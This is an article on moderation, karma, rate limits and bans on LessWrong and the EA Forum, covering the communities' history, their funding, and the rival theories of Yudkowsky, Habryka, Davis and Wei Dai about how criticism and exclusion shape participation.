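# Moderation, Hostility and Participation in AI-Safety and Rationalist Online Communities

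## The forums and their place in AI safety

AI safety is the field concerned with keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because it pursues aims its makers never intended. Much of the field developed outside universities, on a few public websites. The main ones are LessWrong, a forum founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better, and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). The EA Forum is the main forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The rationalist community consists of the people and groups that formed around LessWrong and related blogs. Many of them are also effective altruists, and both movements treat AI as one of the gravest risks to humanity.

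Newcomers learn the field's arguments on these sites, researchers publish there, and at least some of the people who award grants read and comment. A ban, or a comment section people avoid, can therefore hurt a person's career and deprive the field of a critic or a recruit. LessWrong has already gone through one period when most of its users left.

### From the Sequences to the relaunch

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, began a group blog called Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and used his essays from the blog as its first content. He arranged these essays in thematic series, and readers call them the Sequences. They cover probability, bias, evolutionary psychology and the dangers of AI, and regulars expected newcomers to have read them. According to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, around 2013 Yudkowsky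 turned mainly to fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and regular contributor, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex.

Other writers also left LessWrong. Alexander later described a cycle in which the site got a reputation among rationalists as a bad place to post, the writers people wanted to read moved to blogs, Tumblr and Facebook, and the inexperienced users who remained confirmed the reputation. Old regulars came to think of the site as an "abandoned ghost town", according to *Leaving beta*, a 2018 announcement by the team that rebuilt it. Links to the Sequences still brought people in, but they found the recent discussion disappointing and left.

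Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, made the best-known case for reversing this. In *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, Salamon (2016) argued that the problems around AI were too hard for people working separately and that progress required thinking that accumulates. For thinking to accumulate, people must reply to one another, share terms, build on established points, and point out errors expecting somebody to act on them. They need a shared place and shared reading to do this. When writers scatter across separate blogs, an author can ignore a refutation that appeared elsewhere.

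On this view, criticism is part of the forum's purpose, but exclusion is also more serious, because a person who loses access to the single place of conversation has no equivalent place to go.

The people who replied to Salamon agreed little about why others had left. Some thought the site had been too restrictive, while others thought it had hardly restricted anything. One commenter blamed unclear ownership and rules that had driven away the site's best writers. This commenter wrote that the taboo on politics was among Alexander's stated reasons for starting his blog, and that the insistence that authors post on LessWrong itself had driven Hanson away. Another replied that the comments on Alexander's blog were a perfect illustration of why politics should stay out. A third complained about newcomers who wanted to debate philosophy without having read the Sequences, and had nearly stopped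 commenting because it was no longer rewarding. Another user objected that regulars told people to read the Sequences even when the Sequences didn't answer the point, and that this habit made LessWrong look like a cult. These are the impressions of a few people who still cared enough to write.

Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace and Raymond Arnold did most of the rebuilding, with $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and $10,000 from an individual donor. They opened a test version at a separate address in September 2017. They stayed close to the old rule on politics. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, an early statement of the new site's norms, allowed experienced users to discuss politics out of newcomers' sight and discouraged articles meant to rally readers rather than explain something to them.

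In March 2018, users voted on whether the new site should move to the lesswrong.com address, though rationalists often recall the ballot as handing the site to Habryka's team. The team had announced the vote in 2017 and limited it to users with at least 1,000 karma, the score that others' votes confer. If they refused, the likely alternative was a static archive of the old articles, since no other team had come forward. The *LW Migration Announcement* reported that 102 of the 376 eligible users voted to migrate and 15 to archive. Migration therefore won 87% of the votes, but fewer than a third of eligible users voted. The result is good evidence that established users preferred an active site to an archive, but weak evidence of consent to any particular way of moderating, because moderation was not on the ballot and newer users could not vote.

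The ambiguity has mattered since. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, an essay defending a friend whom Habryka had barred from the site, contrasts two views of LessWrong. On one, it is a cultural institution that the team inherited, and it ought to have room for long-standing members whose style the moderators dislike. On the other, it belongs to the people who rebuilt it, who may run it as they see fit. The essay grants that the ownership view may have merit and objects mainly to anyone switching between the two when convenient. Habryka has said he is comfortable governing with few checks because people can read and talk elsewhere. A commenter under Salamon's post made much the same point in 2016, saying that users' power over a site's ruler lies in their ability to leave. How much power this gives them depends on how far Salamon's project has succeeded.

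### Who runs the forums, and who pays

Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that Habryka heads, runs LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and a conference campus called Lighthaven. It depends on donations. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Habryka put the year's spending of donated money at $3.1 million, including about $1.7 million for LessWrong and the other projects apart from Lighthaven. He asked for $2 million for 2026 and expected to close the organisation if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026 the donation page, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed a total of $1,457,155.

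Lightcone's largest institutional backer is the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy, a large EA-aligned grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, used to fund Lightcone but no longer does. Habryka attributes this to "some kind of blacklist", while Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the foundation supplying the money had decided to stop funding the whole area.

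LessWrong had 4.2 million unique visitors and 22 million page views in 2025, by Habryka's figures, and nearly twice as many users as in earlier years. He has guessed that between 3,000 and 30,000 people take an active part. Some of the site's growth comes from chatbots that recommend it to people who want to talk about AI. Chatbots also write a great many of the submissions, so moderators now spend much of their time rejecting machine-written posts while trying not to miss promising newcomers.

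The AI Alignment Forum is smaller and more technical. It covers alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, and only approved members may post. Lightcone's predecessor team started it so that people could learn the subject without personal access to a handful of researchers. Habryka estimates that in 2017 a beginner working from public material needed more than 200 hours to learn the basics, if it was possible at all, and that by 2020 the best posts had cut this to 20 or 30 hours.

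CEA, a charity, runs the EA Forum, which it took over at the request of the forum's founder, Ryan Carey. When the old software neared the end of its life, CEA decided to rebuild the forum on LessWrong's code. CEA's *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* also included plans for a separate "community" section. Habryka, once among the EA Forum's most active commenters, no longer posts there and advises others to stop posting there. People who write on the forum also share the reputation of effective altruism, a movement that has close ties to the leading AI companies and faces accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour, as eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported.

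Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, succeeded Slate Star Codex and has paying subscribers, though most posts are free. Its readers have a subreddit (a discussion board on Reddit), a Discord chat server and a bulletin board, all of which *Open Thread 413*, one of the blog's regular discussion posts, describes as unofficial. In *Rationalists*, a critical primer on the movement, Kleske (2026) calls the blog the movement's cultural centre and credits it with drawing in people who would never get through the Sequences.

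Researchers also talk and activist groups organise on other Discord servers and in loose circles of accounts on X. One such group is PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. No single body runs all of these spaces. A Discord server's administrators can remove a member without public notice, and X users can block one another under rules the company sets. Much of what happens there leaves no record that an outsider could check.

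### How readers become researchers

The best figures on recruitment come from Open Philanthropy, which in 2020 and 2023 asked people it considered to be doing promising work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks what had helped them get into that work. About 350 people answered in 2023. When they picked their most important influences from a long list, roughly 125 named 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, 90 named university groups and 70 named EA conferences. Yudkowsky's writing got 45 mentions and the rest of LessWrong got 40. LessWrong is an important route into the field, but not the main one, though Habryka points out that it costs little for what it achieves.

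Rose, whose team ran the surveys, warned that they probably could not detect harm because they included only people for whom things had gone well. This is survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from asking only those who stayed. A capable student who read three hostile threads in 2019 and chose another career would not be among the 350 respondents.

Other routes are less formal. Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* led readers to LessWrong. In the *2022 Survey Results*, a small poll of LessWrong users, more than a quarter of those who answered the referral question said they had come that way. In 2018 a meetup organiser in San Francisco wrote in a comment on *Leaving beta* that the site was still the group's largest source of newcomers. One donor to Lightcone, who had studied philosophy at the University of North Carolina, recalled having little success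 discussing AI risk with people there, whereas on LessWrong he could post a rough idea and get answers quickly. The feedback attracted him, although it drives some other people away.

### Karma, rate limits and bans

Karma is the score that a post, comment or user gains from other users' votes. It affects what readers see, and on both LessWrong and the EA Forum the votes of high-karma users can count for more. If, for example, a veteran's vote is worth three points and a newcomer's is worth one, two veterans who dislike a comment cancel out six newcomers who like it. This gives more weight to people who know the subject and the site's habits, but also to whatever those people already believe. In a comment on Salamon's post, a reader who had been on LessWrong for about three years said that if only accounts above some threshold could vote, people without standing would post generally accepted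 views to gain it. The same reader had noticed weaker comments on Slate Star Codex and conceded that a filter might be useful. The team that relaunched LessWrong carried over old karma, so users kept the standing they had earned before 2018.

Moderators can take stricter measures, such as rate limits and site bans. A rate limit caps how often a user may post or comment, say once a day, which makes it hard to keep up a live argument. A site ban bars a user from the whole forum, temporarily or permanently.

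An author ban, by contrast, only stops a commenter from replying under the posts of the author who imposed it. The commenter can still write everywhere else on the site and can publish a rebuttal as a separate post. Achmiz's defender regards author bans as the milder remedy because they let people avoid a critic without removing him for everyone else. But readers look for objections directly beneath an article, and an author ban can remove the person most likely to raise them there.

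### Three things that people call toxic

In research on online discussion, toxicity usually means rude or hostile comments that are likely to make people leave. Large studies measure it with a text classifier, a program that scores each comment. In arguments about the rationalist and EA forums, people use the word more broadly and often mean different things by it.

Sometimes "hostility" means harsh criticism of ideas. A commenter asks for a definition, then for an example, then says that neither makes sense. Achmiz's defender calls this questioning a service because an author who cannot answer learns that the idea was weaker than it felt. The same thread can also fit Habryka's description, in which a writer puts great effort into a post and commenters tear apart a side point with an air of superiority.

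Views can be offensive in content even when they are politely expressed. The standard example is claims about inherited differences between races, which circulate under the label "human biodiversity". The idea is familiar enough on LessWrong that the 2022 survey asked how favourably respondents regarded it. A classifier that looks for insults may not flag a courteous essay on the subject, and a moderator who polices only tone will not object to it, but readers whom the essay ranks as inferior may still stop reading.

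Mistreatment means harassment, threats, retaliation or sexual misconduct. When it occurs, much of it happens offline, in workplaces and shared houses and at events, so forum moderators can address only part of it. The evidence is mostly testimony, which the accused often dispute. Criticism can turn into mistreatment, as when someone pursues one author from thread to thread, but a rule against bluntness would not help a person whose employer is threatening them.

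Harsh criticism, offensive views and mistreatment can each drive people away from a forum, and so can efforts to suppress them. Harsh criticism may drive away an author who gives up after a bad thread, while restraining it may drive away the critic and the readers who came for the critic. Offensive views are likely to drive away the people they demean, but banning them is likely to drive away people who take any forbidden topic as a sign that the forum has stopped being honest. Hardly anyone defends mistreatment, so the question about suppressing it is how the forum handles accusations. People may leave because they think an accusation is false or a punishment unfair, or because nobody acted.

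## Arguments for and against strict moderation

If harsh criticism and suppressing it both drive people away, a moderator has to judge which loss is worse. Rationalists have been writing theories about this since before LessWrong existed. They argue mostly from analogy and personal experience, and seldom from counts of the people who left.

### Gardens and fools

The best-known argument for moderating early and firmly is Yudkowsky's *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009), which describes how a community declines in stages. Good discussion attracts knowledgeable people. Then someone joins whose comments are poor ("a fool", in Yudkowsky's word), and the level drops a little. It drops further if the newcomer is just articulate enough that regulars feel they must correct him, because the corrections take over the conversation. The regulars stay because they have invested in the community,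 but fewer good newcomers join. When a second fool arrives, the two start talking to each other, and the members with the highest standards and the best opportunities elsewhere leave.

In Yudkowsky's account, nobody intervenes because the harm at each stage looks too small to justify censorship. He thought people with an academic background were especially prone to this mistake. A university can allow open debate because high fees and the fear of bad grades keep most disruptive people out or quiet, while anyone can join a website. He also suspected that an old egalitarian instinct to resist would-be chiefs leads members to treat a moderator as a usurper. He advised acting well before the case is beyond doubt, and on LessWrong he applied this to ordinary users too. He guessed that when users wanted to downvote a comment but worried that they merely disagreed with it, the comment really was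 bad nine times out of ten.

Yudkowsky had watched several communities decay in this way, and had often run the server himself. But he did not count the lightly moderated forums that lasted or the strict ones that emptied, so he identified one way forums can fail but not how often it happens. It is also unclear what counts as a forum's death. In *On pruning an overgrown garden*, the manager of another large online community reports that the experts who built it are gone, yet it is still alive in some sense. Losing its experts would still count as failure for a forum meant to advance a research field.

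It can be hard to tell a fool from a person with an unfamiliar view. *Discourse Norms: Moderators Must Not Bully* describes how a public forum shrinks into a clique. When a newcomer arrives with ideas that are unusual for the place, the regulars attack the newcomer, often meanly, and the moderators side with the regulars, who are their friends. Yudkowsky thought that people alleged such abuse far more often than it occurred, and that a community which did suffer from it was probably not worth saving. He thought unhappy members should leave, as he once had. That advice is harder to follow if LessWrong is the single shared forum that Salamon wanted.

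### Evaporative cooling

Two years earlier, Yudkowsky (2007) had given almost the opposite advice in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, which tried to explain why some cults seem to grow more fervent after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people who have given up a great deal for a belief cannot bear to admit the mistake and so believe harder. Yudkowsky suggested that a group might become more fervent even if no individual did. Physicists can cool a trapped gas by letting the fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Similarly, when a group suffers a shock, the doubters who had restrained it are likely to leave first.

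Suppose ten members hold positions from 1, the most sceptical, to 10, the most committed. The average is 5.5. If the members at 1, 2 and 3 leave, the average rises to 7, although nobody has changed their mind. The member at 4 was 1.5 points below the average and is now 3 below it, so the group's next quarrel may well be with someone it used to consider moderate. The remaining members also hear fewer objections, which may lead some of them to adopt more extreme views.

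Yudkowsky concluded that a group should not expel anyone until well after expulsion seems justified. In a footnote to the same essay, he said he would exclude spammers, trolls and, from technical mailing lists, even kindly people who did not know the subject. But he was wary of expelling an articulate troll, because he thought one resident contrarian makes milder dissenters look reasonable. He added that this theory might not have served him well in practice. By 2009 he regarded articulate nuisances as especially damaging. His two essays give the same advice about spam but conflicting advice about articulate, persistent objectors, the kind of commenter at the centre of LessWrong's 2025 dispute.

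Members can produce the same shift without a moderator. On a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities, Yudkowsky saw a small group of social democrats insult the libertarians until most of the libertarians left or stopped posting, which moved the list's politics to the left.

Some of the historical evidence has since weakened. Yudkowsky cited *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 study of a flying-saucer group near Chicago, which reported that believers sought converts more eagerly after a predicted flood did not come. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) used newly unsealed archives and found that the group had recruited actively beforehand, that its leader recanted and that the group soon dissolved. Later studies of other failed prophecies generally found that the failures weakened conviction or recruitment. Kelly also argues that survivorship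 bias leads scholars to overestimate how often cults last. This removes a leading example of what Yudkowsky wanted to explain, but the arithmetic still holds in any group whose doubters are more likely to leave.

A few departures can shift a group's average belief only slightly. *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs: current example*, a 2011 LessWrong post, discussed a polygamous Mormon splinter sect whose leader had gone to prison, and pointed out that only 1% of members had left. If a hundred people hold positions from 1 to 100, the departure of the most sceptical raises the average from 50.5 to 51. If a group's beliefs harden noticeably after so few departures, the people who stayed must have changed. In *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy* (2023), Habryka suggested that this happens when insecure members compete to show devotion, those unwilling to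 keep up leave, and their departure raises the standard for everyone else.

People who leave a forum may differ from those who stay in something other than opinion, such as their tolerance for blunt comments. If the three most easily hurt members of a ten-person forum leave, the average opinion about AI may not change, but the remaining seven will truthfully report that bluntness bothers them little.

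### Sneering and mutual praise

In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) explains why he banned Achmiz, a prolific critic, for three years, and sets out a more detailed theory. He describes two states, which he calls "attractors", that online communities tend to slide into.

In the "sneer attractor", people attack something without saying exactly what is wrong with it. Each reader fills in their own complaint, so a crowd can seem to agree even when its members have no reason in common, and anyone who asks for the reason gets an ironic reply. Habryka thinks sneerers can do this because they are not trying to build anything together. His examples include SneerClub, a Reddit board that mocks rationalists. If LessWrong became like this, he would expect writers to stop offering new ideas and the site to die quietly.

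In the "LinkedIn attractor", named after the professional networking site, colleagues gain by praising each other but not by criticising each other, so they keep disputes private and public comment turns into empty approval. This hurts outsiders who need to know whom to trust. Habryka imagines doctors who band together to refuse a trial that would show which of them are most effective. A group can also praise its own members while sneering at everyone else.

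Habryka granted that Achmiz's comments helped to keep LessWrong from becoming like LinkedIn, but he worried more about sneering. Zack Davis, a friend of Achmiz who defended him in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, objects that Achmiz does not sneer. Davis argues that sneerers refuse to state their complaint, whereas Achmiz states his and answers questions about it at length. Habryka finds contempt in what the comments imply, and holds a commenter partly responsible when many readers keep hearing the same insult. Davis replies that people will always suspect a persistent critic of thinking poorly of them, sometimes rightly, and that a forum which consistently punished this would become like LinkedIn. Both men fear that outcome, but they disagree about whether a moderator should act on a judgement that the commenter has not stated.

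People outside the rationalist community have noticed similar behaviour. Jeff Atwood, who helped build the forum software Discourse, warns against "endless contrarianism" in *What If We Could Weaponize Empathy?* His example is an atheist who joins a religious forum just to tell members that religion is futile. Atwood asks whether such arguments are what the community is for. They clearly aren't on a religious forum, but the answer is less clear for LessWrong because finding errors is part of its purpose.

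One commenter under Habryka's post thought the most important question was whether places known for intellectual progress generally have harsh, blunt criticism. Another replied that they clearly do not, and that people who think candour must hurt lack a skill. That reply was an impression, and a historical comparison of such places would be better evidence.

### The cost of answering a critic

Habryka's case also rests on the time authors need to answer critics. He guesses that a reply good enough to satisfy onlookers takes about five times as long to write as the critical comment that prompted it. At that rate, an author would need five hours to answer ten comments that took a critic one hour to write. A hostile critic could therefore wear out almost any author, however good the author's work was. Habryka compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a website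 with more requests than it can answer.

The ratio does little harm where people trust one another. In a university seminar, someone who keeps asking easily answered questions loses standing, and colleagues ask them to interrupt less. On a forum people come and go, so few notice the pattern. The critic can drop out at any point without blame, but an author usually feels obliged to respond. Habryka suspects that voting makes this worse, because about three replies into a thread most readers have stopped voting and a handful of very active users determine which side seems to have the site's support. He said he was not confident of this and does not normally look at vote data.

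Davis answers that checking an argument normally takes less effort than producing one. A reader can ask in a minute where a step came from, even if answering takes the author an hour, and this is as true of excellent questions as of bad ones. In Davis's view, authors who want to be right should welcome persistent critics, who check their work for free, and anyone can downvote a weak question. Authors are also rewarded for the extra work, since thorough answers often get high karma and probing questions rarely do.

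Davis is right that the ratio alone cannot show that a critic is doing harm. How often the questions expose a real flaw matters more. If each answer takes half an hour and one question in two exposes a flaw, the author spends an hour per flaw, which is time well spent. If only one in twenty does, the author spends ten hours per flaw, and many people would rather stop posting. In his guidance to users, Habryka warns against asking many questions of which few prove valuable. But he leaves the moderators to judge which ones are, and a critic and an author are likely to disagree widely about how many that is.

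Downvoting may also filter comments less than Davis supposes. A LessWrong team member wrote in the comments on *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, a 2018 announcement that users returned to in 2025, that users almost never downvote comments and that karma has little effect on which ones readers see.

Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer, argued under Habryka's post that criticism is thankless. In this view, readers forget a correct criticism along with the post it rebutted, while a mistaken one remains as an embarrassment beneath a popular post. Wei Dai concluded that a quick question is the sensible way to raise a doubt, and that a forum that discourages such questions will get "less criticism not better criticism". Habryka replied that writing posts is just as thankless, and that he and other frequent critics are more willing to comment when they don't have to face threads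 of the kind he described. Wei Dai answered that a good post can make its author known for years, whereas a comment that discredits a post is usually forgotten with it.

### Harsher penalties for deniable offences

To decide how severe a punishment should be, Habryka borrowed a rule from the economics of crime. An offence is worth committing if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. To deter it, then:

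penalty > gain ÷ chance of being caught

If an offender gains 10 from each offence and moderators catch one in five, the penalty must be above 50 to deter the offender. If moderators caught every offence, anything above 10 would be enough. Habryka applies this reasoning to veiled aggression, which is harder to recognise than an open insult because a contemptuous question can pass for curiosity. He argues that moderators will therefore miss most cases and must punish the ones they catch more heavily.

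A commenter objected that the rule accounts only for guilty people who escape punishment. Offences that are hard to prove probably also lead to more innocent people being punished. For example, a blunt but honest critic might gain 2 from posting and have a one-in-twenty chance of being mistaken for an aggressor. If the penalty is 10, the expected loss is 0.5 and the critic still posts, but raising the penalty to 50 makes the expected loss 2.5, which is more than the gain, so the critic keeps quiet. Habryka agreed in his reply that he had left out false positives and that they are a risk with this kind of misbehaviour.

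The rule may also encourage rudeness. A reader who suspects that an author has no real examples can ask for some or accuse the author of bluffing. Davis points out that the accusation is more unpleasant and may be false. If moderators punish the polite question more heavily because it might conceal contempt, a critic is better off making the accusation.

The threat of a site ban can deter people only as much as they value the site. Habryka tells dissatisfied users that giving up LessWrong probably isn't a big deal, though he also says that a ban limits a person's role in the wider community. If leaving is a small loss for someone, the threat will do little to deter them, and a ban will work only by removing them.

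### The archipelago

LessWrong's moderators had hoped to avoid choosing one standard for everyone. Under their "archipelago" model, each author sets the rules for comments on their own posts and can keep out unwelcome commenters. According to the 2018 announcement, this would make life better for the best authors and let different cultures compete. The team regarded the front page as a public forum for the whole community, but authors might feel punished if they lost control of the comments when a post was promoted there. As a compromise, the team let only authors with high karma moderate their front-page posts.

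Raymond Arnold, one of the moderators, defended letting authors ban commenters from their own posts. He argued that some commenters are unbearable to one author but harmless to another, so banning them from the whole site would be excessive. He added that authors need not give everyone access to their audience. In remarks that Habryka later republished, he said he was less comfortable with authors banning people from posts that propose norms for the whole site, and leaned towards requiring authors to let everyone comment on those posts.

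Wei Dai objects that letting authors ban commenters demands "too much of people's rationality". He argues that authors have to judge their critics when their own judgment is most likely to be biased, and that they are tempted to silence the most effective ones. He does not trust himself with this power and has decided not to ban anyone. He also thinks a ban discourages other critics and makes it harder to see that an author is ignoring objections.

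A LessWrong team member replied, with about 85% confidence, that bad commenters had driven away many more good critics than the threat of bans had. The team member based this estimate on hundreds of interviews, including some with people who had decided to post elsewhere. Another participant in the discussion answered that nobody could know which had driven away more, because some of the people driven away had never posted. The interviews reached part of that group, but the team's interviewer was also a party to the dispute.

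As an alternative, Wei Dai proposed letting authors mute a commenter. The author would no longer see the comments, but everyone else would, marked as muted. This should satisfy authors who only want to avoid unpleasant exchanges. If they still insisted on bans, he suspected that they were protecting their status or trying to make criticism harder to find, though he called these hypotheses uncharitable. A moderator objected that other people would answer the muted commenter and draw the author back in. Wei Dai suggested muting the replies too, and was told that readers could not follow two conversations mixed together. The team member added that people who attract an audience by writing well should have some control over the discussion. Muting does not resolve that disagreement, because it spares authors unpleasant exchanges without giving them control over what others discuss.

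The archipelago also depends on authors' willingness to use their powers. Habryka says that Achmiz called for others to censure authors who banned him, and gives this as a reason for banning him from the whole site. Davis, who prefers author bans to a site ban, thinks users must be free to criticise how authors use their bans. Forbidding such criticism would let an author exclude a good critic without having to answer for it, but allowing it means that a timid author will put up with a bad one.

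### Who each theory expects to leave

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that lax moderation drives away a forum's strongest members, who have the highest standards and other places to go. If he is right, they should leave after periods of weak enforcement and continue to do good work elsewhere. In 2007 he argued that sceptics are the first to leave after a scandal or a wave of hostility. Average opinion among those who remain should then move towards that of the committed members, even if no individual changes their mind.

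If Habryka is right about effort, the forum loses authors, especially conscientious ones who try to answer every question. New posts would become rarer while critical comments stayed common, and some authors would return once moderators removed a persistent critic. Davis expects such a removal to favour writers who care less about whether their claims are true, and to discourage those who want others to check their work. If so, errors would go unchallenged for longer after a ban.

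Membership figures would be a poor test of Wei Dai's theory, because discouraged critics may remain active users but raise fewer objections, particularly on posts by authors known for banning people. *Discourse Norms* points to newcomers with unusual views, who may quit after one bad thread and leave almost no record.

More than one of these losses can occur at once. In the comments on Habryka's post, one user said they were closing their account to protest the ban, as Davis would expect. Another said they had been afraid of Achmiz years earlier, and that this was about an eighth of why they drifted away. A bigger reason was the effort of learning all the site's concepts, which different moderation would not have changed.

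## What moderators do in practice

Most of the LessWrong moderators' work concerns new users. In the June 2023 post *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, Raymond Arnold wrote that the team reviewed about 20 posts and comments a day from newish users. A moderator reads a newcomer's first submission before anyone else sees it. If it is published, other users' votes determine how often the newcomer may write again. The EA Forum has adopted the same automatic limits, but it rejects fewer first posts and has more detailed rules about manners.

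### Two early precedents

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described a thought experiment in which a future superintelligent AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, fearing that the idea could harm people who dwelt on it, and kept the subject off the site for several years. The thought experiment became famous anyway as "Roko's basilisk", probably in part because of the deletion. In 2023 the moderators still listed it among the topics on which a newcomer's first post gets extra scrutiny, but for a different reason. According to a comment under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, it attracts anxious people who keep thinking it through, unsuccessfully trying to feel safe.

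The second precedent came in July 2014, when the moderator Kaj Sotala banned a user called Eugine_Nier for mass downvoting, which means voting down a person's comments in bulk to harass them. The case continued after the ban. *LW Moderation*, LessWrong's index of posts on moderation, lists a follow-up by Sotala that August whose title includes "I don't want to deal with this stuff". In December another user asked whether Eugine_Nier was evading the ban. In a later thread, one person wanted to hide from him the comments that moderators had deleted, because he kept reposting them. Another agreed that he deserved a lifetime ban but objected to hiding the record from everyone else. Bulk downvoting could do more damage today, because downvotes can now restrict how often a person may post.

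### Getting a first post accepted

Until 2023, LessWrong's moderators let many weak first posts through and downvoted them. Then a surge of new users arrived who wanted to talk about AI and had little interest in the site's way of reasoning. In April 2023, Arnold announced heavier moderation, especially for newcomers. New users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and people would need a little karma before they could vote.

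He compared LessWrong to a university, which has room for undergraduates but doesn't admit everyone who applies. In the comments, the team described a first post as something like an admissions essay, which should make its main point within about three sentences. Long manifestos and fiction were likely to fail because moderators could not evaluate them quickly. One moderator advised people whose posts on AI fell short to read for about 16 hours, think for another four about one unanswered question, and write up the result. The same moderator was happy to lose people who seemed confused and would not put in those 20 hours.

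Another team member explained the stricter standard as a trade-off between letting in bad posts and wrongly rejecting people. For a given quality of judgement, a moderator can reduce one error only by making more of the other. Which error matters more depends on the number of submissions. If moderators miss one bad post in ten, then two get through in a week with 20 bad submissions, which readers can ignore, but 20 get through in a week with 200. The team member therefore expected to turn away some good contributors when many people were arriving.

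The team began publishing what it rejected so that others could check these decisions. *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the May 2023 announcement, invited users to look for mistakes and challenge them. Moderators usually attach a reason, often from a standard list, such as that the post covers familiar ground on AI, ignores earlier discussion, lacks "rationality basics" or needs a clearer introduction. The announcement also told newcomers to be less afraid of posting, since a rejection with some feedback from moderators hurts less than downvotes from a crowd. One new user, whose first posts had met a jarring reception, wrote that they would much rather have had a clear rejection, ideally with some friendly advice.

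Moderators have the least time for giving advice. In their draft message to rejected authors, they said that they read most appeals but could not promise a reply or a long exchange. They also said that they tried not to reject posts merely because they disagreed with them, and that the best way to disagree with a common view was to address the reasons behind it. A newcomer has to learn those reasons first, so this standard is harder for an outsider to meet than for a regular with the same sound objection.

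### Automatic rate limits

A newcomer who gets through review still has to earn the right to post freely. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator had first suggested a default of one comment a day and one post a week. The limits that followed were looser. They depend on a user's total karma and on "recent karma", the net votes on the user's last 20 posts and comments, leaving out the user's own votes. The stricter limits also require a minimum number of different downvoters, so that one angry reader can't impose them alone. The main limits on comments, as Arnold listed them in January 2025, were these:

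| A user's karma | Limit on comments |
|---|---|
| Total below 5 | 3 a day |
| Total of −1 or lower | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of 1 or lower, total below 2,000 | 3 a day |
| Recent karma of −1 or lower, at least 3 downvoters | 1 an hour |
| Recent karma of −5 or lower, at least 4 downvoters | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of −15 or lower, at least 4 downvoters, total of 500 or less | 1 every 3 days |
| Past month's karma of −30 or lower, at least 5 downvoters, total of −1 or lower | 1 a week |

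Posts have separate limits. Users with less than 5 karma may publish two posts a week, and those with negative total karma may publish one every two weeks. The strictest limit is one post every four weeks. Users are exempt from most limits based on recent karma when they comment on their own posts, but the limits for new users and users with negative total karma still apply.

Arnold compared the limit for negative totals to a spam filter. The limit has no minimum number of downvoters, so one person's vote can trigger it for a newcomer. He expected it to sometimes be unfair to people posting in good faith, and apologised to them, but thought the harm was small because they could try again the next day.

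The protection against a single angry voter can fail when a commenter already has a few downvoters, as people who write a lot often do even when most readers like their comments. Suppose three readers have each downvoted one of a regular's last 20 comments, but other votes leave the regular's recent karma at 3. In an argument, a fourth reader gives two of the comments a strong downvote, worth four points each. Recent karma falls to −5, there are now four downvoters, and the regular may comment only once a day. Arnold acknowledged this flaw after a user complained about it.

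The user who complained had posted sardonic advice on avoiding the limits, such as never stating a correct fact that few readers already know. Another tip was to escape a limit by writing comments so dull that nobody votes on them, which pushes the unpopular ones out of the last 20. Arnold thought the system should not restrict technical comments like this user's, but he didn't want to aim for zero mistakes, because confused people also make technical-looking claims and their presence drives away those doing serious work. The limit disappeared after the complaint. Another user reported waiting seven days to post a single comment and was thinking of leaving. A moderator replied that such a harsh limit after one exchange seemed quite bad.

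A member of LessWrong's team believed that the automatic limits affected very few people, but had not yet checked. *lw account restricted ok for me but not sure about lesswrong* is a complaint from a user under an earlier restriction. In that discussion, a moderator called rate limits an experiment and shared the worry that limiting users to one contribution a day stifles conversation.

### The dispute of April 2024

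Moderators can also impose limits by hand, and in April 2024 a user who had received one published a list of more than a dozen other users who had been limited. The user had looked through their comments for a reason and often found none. Many seemed to be trying hard, and some had good average karma. The limits all appeared to run for the same three weeks. The user asked why LessWrong didn't state a rule, warn people who break it and show them the offending comment, as other sites do.

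A moderator replied that the team was testing a rule that flagged people whose already unpopular comments had drawn several downvotes, he believed five, from users with more than 1,000 karma. Moderators then reviewed each flagged user and limited about 60% of them. He didn't think the rule had an amazing record so far. He also said that people whom moderators limited by hand probably saw no explanation when they tried to comment, and that the team plausibly should have built one.

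Habryka defended every limit on the list. He wrote that he judges comments by what they do to the site, so whether people are genuinely trying has little bearing on his decisions. In his view, even a harmless comment can be worth restricting if it makes better ones harder to find. He thought he owed established users an explanation and a chance to argue, and admitted that the team had fallen short this time. He thought he owed new users relatively little, since he could not explain himself to everyone who wanted to be there. After many hundreds of hours of giving individual feedback, he had concluded that it rarely helps, except with teenagers and people still learning English. He also refused to write precise rules, because people push right up against them, and preferred something like case law.

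Habryka and the user who complained disagreed about whether the user had been warned. Habryka quoted private messages saying that most readers didn't seem to find the user's comments helpful enough, and that "the rate limit is your warning". This convinced one onlooker. The user replied that the messages had not made the point clear, that they were standard text also sent to others, and that autistic readers in particular need plainer language. Moderators had evidently told the user that the comments weren't good enough, but in the quoted messages they did not identify a comment the user could have learned from.

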